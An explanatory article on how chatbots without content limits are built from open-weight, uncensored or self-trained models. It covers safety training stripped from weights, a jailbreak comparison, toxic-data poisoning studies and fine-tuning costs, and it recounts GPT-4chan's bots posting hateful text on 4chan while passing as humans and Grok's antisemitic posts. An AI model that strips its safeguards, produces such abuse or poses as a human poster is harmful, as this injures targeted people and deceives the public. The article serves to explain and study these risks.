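# Chatbots without content limits: how open-weight and self-trained models make them easy to build, and what safety filters can and cannot do

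## What is an "edgy" chatbot, and what kinds of model can it be built on?

An "edgy" chatbot is a conversational program designed to write obscene jokes, insults, explicit sexual role-play, extremist talk, and other material that mainstream services such as ChatGPT usually refuse to write or tone down. The term is colloquial and has no technical definition. Like any other chatbot, an edgy one runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It differs from a tamer chatbot in the text its model learned from, the instructions its builder wrote, and the safeguards its builder kept or dropped.

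Few companies can train a leading language model, but people can build a chatbot without training one. Several firms publish capable models for download, and anyone who downloads one can change it in private.

### What counts as edgy

Chatbots called "edgy" range from ones that swear to ones that help plan a fraud. The law treats these behaviours very differently and varies by country, so the table gives only the usual legal position.

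| Content | Usually lawful | Where it becomes unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity and dark humour | Yes, in nearly all democracies | Blasphemy laws in some countries |
| Insults and slurs | Yes in the United States | Threats and harassment almost everywhere; in Germany, insulting a person is itself an offence |
| Sexual role-play | Yes, as text by and for adults about adult characters, in most Western countries | Sexual text about children in several countries, Canada among them |
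| Extremist talk | Yes in the United States, including praise of violence in the abstract | Incitement to imminent lawless action in the United States; Holocaust denial in Germany; encouragement of terrorism in Britain |
| Help with crime | General facts of the kind found in a textbook or a crime novel | Knowingly helping someone commit an offence, for example with scam messages or malware |

Many of these laws depend on whether there is an audience or a victim, so somebody who reads slurs from a program on their own laptop will seldom break them. Publishing the same text, or sending it to the person it insults, is more likely to be illegal. A few offences also cover private files. In Britain, for example, it is a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

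So the upper rows mostly concern taste and company policy, while the bottom row mostly concerns criminal law. Research does not always cover both. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested models that people had altered to stop them refusing, using requests about such things as election disinformation, criminal instruction and evading regulation. Results like these are good evidence about whether a model will help with harm, but fairly weak evidence about whether it will tell rude jokes.

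### From a message to a reply

Suppose a chatbot plays a foul-mouthed pirate, and a user asks it to mock their new haircut. The deployer, whoever makes the model available to users, has already written a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. This one describes the pirate in a few lines and permits swearing. The software joins the system prompt, any earlier messages and the new request into one text. An external filter, a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model, may then block the request.

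If it does not, the software cuts the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The tokens then pass through the model, whose weights are the numbers that determine what it outputs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, has about 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IThome.

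What comes out is a probability for every token the model knows:

p(next token | all the tokens so far)

The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The model produces a refusal, an answer that declines a request, in the same way. If it refuses to tell a joke, the weights have made the opening words of an apology more likely than the opening words of the joke, and the later tokens continue the apology. An external filter may also check the finished reply before the user sees it.

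Training sets a model's weights. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide. The result is a base model, which continues text in whatever manner the text suggests and has not yet been trained to decline anything.

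Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model into one that answers questions, or to give it a speciality. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline or soften certain answers. In one common form, people judge the model's outputs, and an algorithm rewards the kind they preferred and penalises the kind they disliked. All of these stages adjust the same weights, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the same file as the model's other abilities.

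Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Somebody who downloads a model's weights gets the effects of whatever safety training it had, but not the filter, the system prompt or the rest of the system.

### Proprietary and open-weight models

A proprietary model is one that people can reach only through its provider's service. (The provider is the company that trains a model and, if it is proprietary, runs it.) The service may be a website, an app or an API, which is an interface through which other programs send text to the model. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example, and the strongest one on 3 December 2026 by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

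GPT-4 was proprietary as well. People still use its name as shorthand for a mainstream model, but OpenAI released it in March 2023, replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-4o at the end of April 2025, and released GPT-5 that August. By October 2026, the models Willison (2026) considered as comparisons for a newcomer in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimates that the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell about sixtyfold in 45 months.

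An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, leads this class in Raschka's comparison. When Willison tried it on 23 October 2026, people could use it only through a service, and Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet released them. Moonshot published them on 4 November, which left the model itself unchanged but let other people alter it. Moonshot cannot take that back, because copies are now on other people's machines.

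The main practical difference for the provider is whether it can control how people use the model. Anthropic screens queries to its proprietary models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work, and it can close a user's account. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary by the site Newsroom America of reporting in MIT Technology Review, points out that a downloaded model comes with no such filter and that nobody can revoke access to it.

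A builder who chooses an open-weight model gives up some ability, though less than one might expect. For each open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Counting back 71 days from the Llama release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, so people have been able to download a model of roughly GPT-4's class since the summer of 2024.

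The gap depends on the test. On an index that Willison cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second, behind Claude Opus 5.5. 问舟 reports that it ranked thirteenth among all models on a leaderboard built from real users' tasks. For someone working at home, a model's size is a bigger obstacle than its quality. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, too much for a single consumer graphics card. Most of the altered models that Sokhansanj catalogued are small enough for consumer hardware.

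### Open-weight and open-source

Many people call any downloadable model "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disagrees. Its definition for AI, published in 2024, asks a developer to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release three things:

- the parameters, which include the weights
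- the complete code used to train and run the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

Releasing a model's weights alone therefore does not meet the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. According to its FAQ, volunteers testing the definition passed OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral for missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. The FAQ adds that these results are not certifications.

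The third item is a contested compromise. It requires a full description of the data but lets developers withhold what the law forbids them to share, such as medical records. Critics want all of the data released, since without it nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model. The Open Source Initiative replies that this would limit open-source AI to the small niche of models trained only on open data.

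Other sources use "open-source" more loosely. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro open-source and explains that for AI models the term mainly refers to open weights, while the model's makers call it open-weight on the Kimi blog. *open ai models* (2026), from the analyst firm RedMonk, counts a model as "fully open" if it carries a recognised open-source licence, a test that does not cover the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for.

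Some models do come with everything, mostly those from non-profits and public bodies. Mozilla mentions a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The American research institute Ai2 does the same with its flagship family, which *Olmo 3* introduced in November 2025. It did so again a year later with a set of much smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the smaller models' weights, data and code, along with 1,707 snapshots saved during training.

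A model's weights are enough to run and fine-tune it, while published training data and code mainly help people who want to train a model from scratch. For someone building an edgy chatbot, the difference between open-weight and fully open-source models therefore matters less than the debate over the word "open" suggests.

A self-trained model is one that a developer trains from scratch on data they choose. Every big laboratory does this, but it is also possible on a small scale. The smallest Olmicro model has 275 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's count, and Ai2 pretrained it in about a day on one machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips. It answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. The largest Olmicro model, with 2.7 billion parameters, took about a week on sixteen such machines. A developer who followed the same recipe with different text would have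 a self-trained model with no safety training unless they added some.

### Three routes to an edgy chatbot

The easiest way to build an edgy chatbot is to write a system prompt that gives a mainstream model a rude or lewd persona, without changing the model itself. The provider's safety training, filters and terms of use still apply, so the persona can go only as far as the provider allows, and that limit can change overnight. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for its own chatbot, Grok, to make it less politically correct. For most of a day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X before the company withdrew the change.

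A builder who wants to go past the provider's limits can fine-tune an open-weight model on text with the desired tone. Often, the builder can instead download an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model that someone has already deliberately changed so that it rarely refuses. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, host many of these. The builder can then add a character prompt.

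Such a model is easy to confuse with a jailbroken one, which is a mainstream model that a user has talked into misbehaving. Jailbreaking leaves the model's weights and safety training unchanged, so the user has to repeat the trick each time, and the provider can block it once it becomes known. In a changed model, as Sokhansanj stresses, the restraint has been removed from the weights themselves, so users need no trick, and anyone who copies the model gets the same behaviour.

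The remaining option is a self-trained model, for which the developer chooses all the training data. This gives the most control over tone but takes the most work, because the developer has to train the model to use language before it can be funny or offensive. Few builders need to do this. Even GPT-4chan, a notorious 2022 chatbot unrelated to GPT-4, was made by taking an open-weight model that could already write English and training it further on posts from the forum 4chan.

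## Why does a chatbot take on the tone of the text it is trained on?

Training makes a language model better at predicting the text its developers give it. If that text is full of insults, good predictions will contain insults too. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of contracts will write like a lawyer. This applies to any stage where a model learns by imitation, from pretraining on much of the web to fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations.

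### What training minimises

At each position in a training text, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it (the context). The loss measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(next token | context)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all positions in the data.

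To see which probabilities give the lowest average, suppose that one context turns up many times in the data, and that token x follows it in a share q(x) of cases. If the model gives x the probability p(x), its average loss in that context is −Σ q(x) log p(x), where Σ means a sum over all the tokens. This splits into two terms:

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The term −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p(x) equals q(x) for every token. This follows because log y is at most y − 1, with equality only at y = 1. Setting y = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over the data gives Σ q(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x),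 which is at most zero. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

Now suppose somebody asks a polite chatbot about their new haircut. The chatbot gives an insult a probability of 0.1 and anything else 0.9. Its developer fine-tunes it on conversations in which the answer to such a question is an insult 60% of the time. At the start, the average loss is

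−0.6 × log 0.1 − 0.4 × log 0.9 ≈ 1.42 nats

and it changes with the model's probabilities like this:

| Probability the model gives an insult | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 |

The loss is lowest when p, the probability of an insult, is 0.6, and it rises again beyond that, so this data would teach the chatbot to insult people in three replies out of five. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds, log [p/(1 − p)], is p − 0.6. It flattens from −0.5 at the start to 0 at the minimum.

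The formula is the same for offensive text as for any other text, so replacing "insult" with "compliment" would leave every number unchanged. Training can also make insults less likely. If the chatbot started with a 0.6 probability of producing an insult and the data contained insults only 10% of the time, training would lower that probability to 0.1.

Real training only approximates this. Most long contexts occur just once in the data, so the model has to treat similar contexts alike. It also uses the same weights for every context, so a pattern it learns from one kind of conversation can appear in others. Still, the probabilities depend on the context, and a model can learn to swear after swearing and to answer a polite question politely. A system prompt can therefore change a chatbot's tone by changing the context, as xAI's instructions to Grok did in July 2025. Fine-tuning instead changes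 the probabilities the model gives in a particular context.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known demonstration is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, announced in a video on 3 June 2022. He fine-tuned GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. On the model's documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher gave its intended use as "to reproduce text according to the distribution of its input data", which is close to a definition of the training objective.

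Kilcher used posts that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had already published in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* as material for research on hate speech and disinformation. Their dataset holds 134.5 million posts in about 3.3 million threads, from June 2016 to November 2019. They describe a board with very little moderation, where 4chan keeps content that is distasteful even by its own standards. When they ran the posts through Perspective, a Google classifier that scores text from 0 to 1, 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 35% for insults and 33% for profanity. These figures are rough because a classifier trained on other sites may well misclassify the board's coded slang.

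Kilcher trained the model on the data in a single pass, which gave it little chance to memorize individual posts but was enough for it to pick up the board's habits. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer described trying the online demo four times with harmless tweets as the opening text, and called three of the results "off the rails". One contained a reply that consisted of a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Four trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show the tone carrying over to openings unrelated to 4chan.

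Kilcher then built bots that used the model to post on /pol/, where they passed as human users. According to Mellor's Fortune report, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (2022), ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about 10% of all posts on the board. The 10% figure is plausible, because /pol/ averaged about 112,000 posts a day in the years the dataset covers, and the bots' 15,000 posts a day would be 13% of that.

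Users noticed the flood of posts before they worked out the cause. The board shows a flag for each poster's country, and someone apparently in the Seychelles was replying in thread after thread. Some users suspected a government agent or a whole team. Others suspected a bot, but a few rejected the idea because the replies seemed too human. Blank posts eventually gave the bots away. People on /pol/ often post a picture without any words, and the dataset contains 3.1 million posts with no text. By learning to copy the frequencies in the data, the model also learned to produce posts without text, but the bots could not attach pictures, so these posts came out blank.

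Kilcher was pleased that the bots could discuss events from long after the last training post. They could do this because the thread a bot was replying to was part of its context. The model got the news from other users' posts and replied in the tone it had learned in training.

The documentation also suggests a use for the model as a toxicity detector. For any piece of text, one can compare the probability that GPT-4chan gives it with the probability that GPT-J gives it:

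log p(text | GPT-4chan) − log p(text | GPT-J)

A high value means that fine-tuning on /pol/ made the model more likely to produce the text, which suggests that the text sounds like /pol/. Kilcher calls his first experiments promising but gives no figures there. The measure would also pick up harmless features of the board, such as its in-jokes and its interest in American elections.

### The truthfulness score

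Kilcher claimed that GPT-4chan was "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. He said this because the model had scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA test. The claim sounds absurd to a reader who knows 4chan, but what the test measures explains the score.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. This fits the training objective, because a larger model is better at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions.

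On the multiple-choice part of the test, GPT-J and GPT-3 did worse than chance because they favoured popular wrong answers. Andrey Kurenkov pointed out in the online magazine The Gradient (2022) that GPT-4chan also scored below chance. It scored 0.225 on the main multiple-choice task, where random guessing scores 0.226, a difference of about one question in 817. Kurenkov's explanation is that fine-tuning on forum posts made the model forget some of the misconceptions GPT-J had learned, so its answers became closer to random. By that logic, fine-tuning GPT-J on meaningless strings of characters should have produced an even better score.

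GPT-4chan also did better than GPT-J when it had to write its own answers. In this part of the test, an answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so a model that often ignores the question could do well by making true but irrelevant remarks. Kurenkov did not check how often GPT-4chan did this. The classifier that grades the answers was also probably not trained on writing like GPT-4chan's, which makes its grades less reliable.

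The result was a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it is poor evidence that training on 4chan makes a chatbot honest. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, an essay for a journal on computing and culture, calls the result a legitimate contribution to AI research, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also found it interesting. Mellor reports that Kilcher admitted the benchmark might be at fault, although Kurenkov could find no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way.

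### How Hugging Face and other researchers responded

When Kilcher released the video, he also put the trained model on Hugging Face for anyone to download, but he did not publish the code for the bots. He had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks beforehand, and a staff member later wrote that the company should have asked him to wait.

Hugging Face at first kept GPT-4chan up. Delangue, replying in the thread KCramer had started, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought researchers could learn from the model. He wanted it kept up only if the documentation and the video carried clear warnings and the demo on the page stayed off, so that using the model took some effort. Commenters replied that the demo was the smaller risk, since anyone who downloaded the weights could produce thousands of posts. Hugging Face then rushed out a feature for restricting access to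 models, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards stopped downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several of them put copies elsewhere.

Kilcher asked what he could do to bring the model back. In *Conditions for availability*, another thread on the same page, he was told that Hugging Face would block it indefinitely. The staff saw some research value in the model but could not find a licence or access procedure that would restrict it to researchers.

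Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, had been among the first to object. Oakden-Rayner argued that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge, many of them probably teenagers, and had then let anyone repeat the experiment. Oakden-Rayner did not object to training a model on 4chan and studying it, but suggested that researchers should have to apply for access, as they do for sensitive medical data.

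Kilcher asked critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that nobody could cause with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or a list of swear words. He called the project a prank, and said that bots and foul language were "completely expected on /pol/". The project began more seriously. Kurenkov found messages on Kilcher's chat server about a plan to write a paper treating the bots as a kind of Turing test, but Kilcher later dropped the plan.

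Nobody seems to have documented an injury to a particular person, so Kilcher had a point about the evidence. His comparison with GPT-J is weaker, because there would have been no reason to fine-tune GPT-J if it were already just as good at imitating /pol/. As Kurenkov argued in The Gradient, publishing the finished model spared other people the work of training one, and many more people could program a bot to post its output. Kilcher answered that the extra help was real but too small to matter. They disagreed about the size of that effect, which neither side had measured.

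On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published an open letter condemning the deployment of the model. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Papasavva and Zannettou, who had helped compile the training data. The signatories accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, for example to detect more of it. But they objected that Kilcher had put thousands of hateful posts on a public forum while hiding that a machine wrote them, and said "his actions deserve censure".

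Some critics of the experiment also disliked the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Dustin Tran of Google Brain, who opposed the unrestricted release but thought that a public letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Vee doubted that there was an "AI community" whose norms Kilcher could have broken. Most of the signatories worked at universities and large companies, while free models, data and courses had opened the field to thousands of people with no such employer and no ethics board. Vee also asked whether others shared the responsibility, including Hugging Face, the anonymous posters and the researchers who had collected the posts, which was an awkward question for two of the signatories.

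### Toxic text that gets in by accident

Kilcher chose his data for its tone, but a developer can build a similar chatbot by accident, because ordinary conversation logs often contain abuse. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways abuse can get into training data. Somebody may plant toxic conversations in a public dataset or on a forum from which developers copy text, or a supplier may sell bad data. Even without an attacker, a developer may collect toxic conversations from a site such as Reddit.

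A chatbot that keeps learning from its users after its release can also pick up their tone. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. According to AI Business, 4chan users banded together to send it offensive messages, and Tay began to post offensive remarks about immigration, sex and genocide. Microsoft apologised and later launched a successor, Zo, which it shut down in 2019 after users had tried the same thing. Tay is an imperfect example of learned tone, because some of its worst posts were phrases that users had told it to repeat word for word. Microsoft has published little about how the rest of Tay worked.

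Cheruvu and colleagues measured the effect under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned three models on friendly small talk between paid volunteers. Then they did it again with a training set of 40,000 exchanges in which 12,000, or 30%, had offensive replies. They gave each finished chatbot 1,000 offensive messages and 1,000 harmless ones, and a classifier counted the toxic replies. For the offensive messages, the results were:

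| Model | Trained on friendly data only | Trained on data with 30% offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 400 million parameters | 4.6% toxic | 14.2% toxic |
| BART, 140 million parameters | 2.5% toxic | 22.8% toxic |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 8.8% toxic | 50.8% toxic |

Llama 2 Chat changed the most, even though Meta had given it safety training. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers set the classifier to avoid false alarms, and in their checks it caught only about 60% of toxic replies.

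The chatbots were almost never toxic in reply to harmless messages. Their training data had paired friendly messages with friendly replies, and the models learned this pattern too. GPT-4chan's fine-tuning data had no such friendly exchanges, which may be why it could give a toxic reply to a harmless tweet. A toxic chatbot can therefore pass a developer's test made up of polite questions and still give toxic replies to the first rude user.

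The study does not show how toxic a chatbot would become from raw Reddit logs. The researchers mixed in the offensive replies on purpose, and 30% is a large share. The loss is the same however a sentence got into the data, so the same mechanism applies to raw logs, but the numbers may differ. The researchers cite earlier work in which toxic examples were enough to have an effect at 1% of the training set.

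Deleting the toxic examples before training only partly solved the problem. With three different classifiers as the filter, Llama 2 Chat still gave toxic replies to between 28% and 38% of the offensive messages. Filters did worse on replies that are harmful only in context, such as agreeing with a bigoted remark or brushing aside signs of distress. Perspective detected only about a fifth of the replies that ignored distress.

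What worked better was to replace the examples the classifier had flagged, so that the model saw the same rude message followed by a kind or neutral reply. Cheruvu and colleagues then added a further round of training with a different objective, direct preference optimisation. For a message x with a good reply g and a toxic reply t, training tries to maximise

log σ( β × ( log [π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)] − log [π(t|x) / π₀(t|x)] ) )

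Here π is the probability the model gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this round, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from where it started. The value goes up when the good reply becomes more likely than it was and the toxic one less likely. Unlike the next-token loss, this objective includes a judgement about which text is better, which a person or a classifier has to supply. In all but one of the researchers' set-ups, Llama 2 Chat gave toxic replies less often with both steps than with friendly data alone, even when the classifiers missed a great deal.

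### Sounding human and swearing well

A forum's tone includes more than its slurs. For *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), researchers had a language model rewrite exchanges from /pol/ to remove the toxicity while keeping the facts. They then fine-tuned Flash 8B, a small Google model, on the cleaned text. The fine-tuned model answered 92% of questions correctly in a quiz on facts from the original posts, so the cleaning had kept much of the information. The researchers also asked a larger model, Gemini Pro 1.5, to spot machine-written replies. It failed to detect Flash 8B's replies 4% of the time before the fine-tuning and 31% afterward. Fooling another model is a weak test of style, but the result suggests that a developer could get a looser, more human voice from forum text without the abuse.

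Making a model convincingly abusive is harder than stopping it from refusing. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used several open-weight models with their refusals disabled to write rude versions of ordinary sentences. The models complied, but their insults had little variety. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used the same swear word 15,413 times. People who had written rude sentences for an earlier dataset used that word 2,678 times, and they used 390 different insults in all, compared with 293 to 386 for the models.

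The researchers wanted the rude sentences as training data for a detoxifier, a program that rewrites abusive text in neutral words. They trained one detoxifier on the human sentences and others on the machine-written ones, then scored each on how well it removed the abuse, kept the meaning and produced fluent text. The detoxifier trained on human writing scored 0.481. Those trained on machine-written versions of the same kind of sentences scored 0.428 to 0.459, or 5% to 11% lower. When the models that wrote the training sentences had started from negative film reviews instead, the detoxifiers' scores were 25% to 33% lower.

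Pletenev and colleagues blame the narrow vocabulary, but their figures support this only weakly. The sentences based on film reviews generally contained at least as wide a range of insults as the other machine-written ones, but detoxifiers trained on them performed much worse. The larger drop came mostly from a loss of meaning, since adding insults to an already negative review tends to distort it. Among the other machine-written sets, the one that produced the best detoxifier had only 310 different insults, fewer than three of the others had.

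The repetition is clear from the counts, and it is what we would expect from the training objective. Disabling refusals lets a model write insults but adds no new training text, so the model uses whatever swearing its earlier training made most likely. GPT-4chan, by contrast, was trained on millions of posts from which it could learn a particular community's slang and grudges. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches directly, and newer models may swear more imaginatively than the ones in this study, which date from 2024 and 2025. For now, a builder who wants a distinctive rude voice will probably have to find or write examples of it.

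## How much data, money and hardware does such a chatbot take?

Fine-tuning a small open-weight model to write in a new voice can cost a few dollars in computing, and an ordinary laptop can run the result. Pretraining the same model would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most small developers therefore start from a model that somebody else has paid to train.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning compared

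A common rule of thumb for the amount of arithmetic in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, which is known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Developers of open-weight models now go far beyond that, because extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, recent models had used 20 times the Chinchilla ratio by August 2025, or about 400 tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters would then be trained on about 3.2 trillion tokens.

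Fine-tuning needs only enough text to show the behaviour the developer wants. For example, 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would total 10 million tokens. The table assumes a data-centre chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model | 3.2 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 107,000 | $320,000 |
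| Fine-tuning it on 10,000 conversations | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 | $1 |

The $1 estimate is optimistic because small jobs use chips less efficiently, and developers usually go through the data more than once and try several versions. Tens of dollars is more realistic. Larger models cost more. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* mentions that a team studying safeguards fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology.

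Real pretraining runs vary widely in size. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, took 5.5 × 10²³ operations, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. On the table's assumptions, that is about $1.1 million and $12 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Ai2's smallest Olmicro model took about 190 chip-hours, which would cost less than $600, and the largest took about 21,500, or $65,000. An individual can afford to pretrain a model, but not one that converses as well as the models they could download for free.

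Data is another obstacle to pretraining a model from scratch. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, on 18 trillion tokens, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Even at 50 tokens per post, the whole /pol/ dataset has fewer than 7 billion tokens, about 0.04% as many. That was still plenty for fine-tuning GPT-4chan.

Well-funded companies also build on other people's models. The coding company Cursor fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's latest survey of its own site, reports more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

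### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model. For each weight, the training algorithm also stores the latest adjustment, two running averages of past adjustments and usually a more precise copy of the weight itself. In a common set-up this takes 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model that needs only 16 GB to run. Each customised version is also a full-size file.

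Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way around both problems, called low-rank adaptation. A language model's weights are mostly arranged in large tables, or matrices. The developer freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

y = Wx + BAx

Here x is the list of numbers going into that part of the model, and y is the list coming out. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, such as 16. With r = 16, multiplying by A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and multiplying by B turns those 16 into 4,096 corrections.

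- Entries in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- Entries in B and A together: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many

The product BA is as large as W, but its entries cannot vary independently, because every correction is a mixture of the same 16 patterns, the columns of B. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task requires only a few such patterns. They initially set B to zero, so that training starts from the unchanged model.

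Their experiments supported the guess. On RoBERTa large, a language model with 355 million parameters, they trained only 0.8 million numbers and got an average score of 89.0 on eight language tests, compared with 88.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, they could use a rank of 4 and adapt two matrices in each of its 96 layers. Those matrices are 12,288 entries wide, which gives

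96 × 2 × (2 × 12,288 × 4) ≈ 18.9 million trained numbers

or about 0.01% of the model. The file holding the changes took up 35 MB instead of 350 GB, so a hundred customised versions would fit in 354 GB rather than 35 TB.

Low-rank adaptation has a smaller effect on memory and training time. Training GPT-3 still took 350 GB of memory, down from 1.2 TB, because the frozen model has to stay in memory. Training was only about a quarter faster, since every token still passes through the whole model. Hu and colleagues expected harder tasks to need more trained parameters. A change of tone is probably an easy case, because the model can already produce the language and most of the words.

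After training, the developer can add BA to W and save the result as an ordinary model, which runs exactly as fast as the original. The developer can also publish the small file alone, and anyone who has the original model can add the new voice to it. *BaLoRA* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, still starts from the same equation.

### Quantization

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. The memory needed for the weights is easy to work out:

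bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

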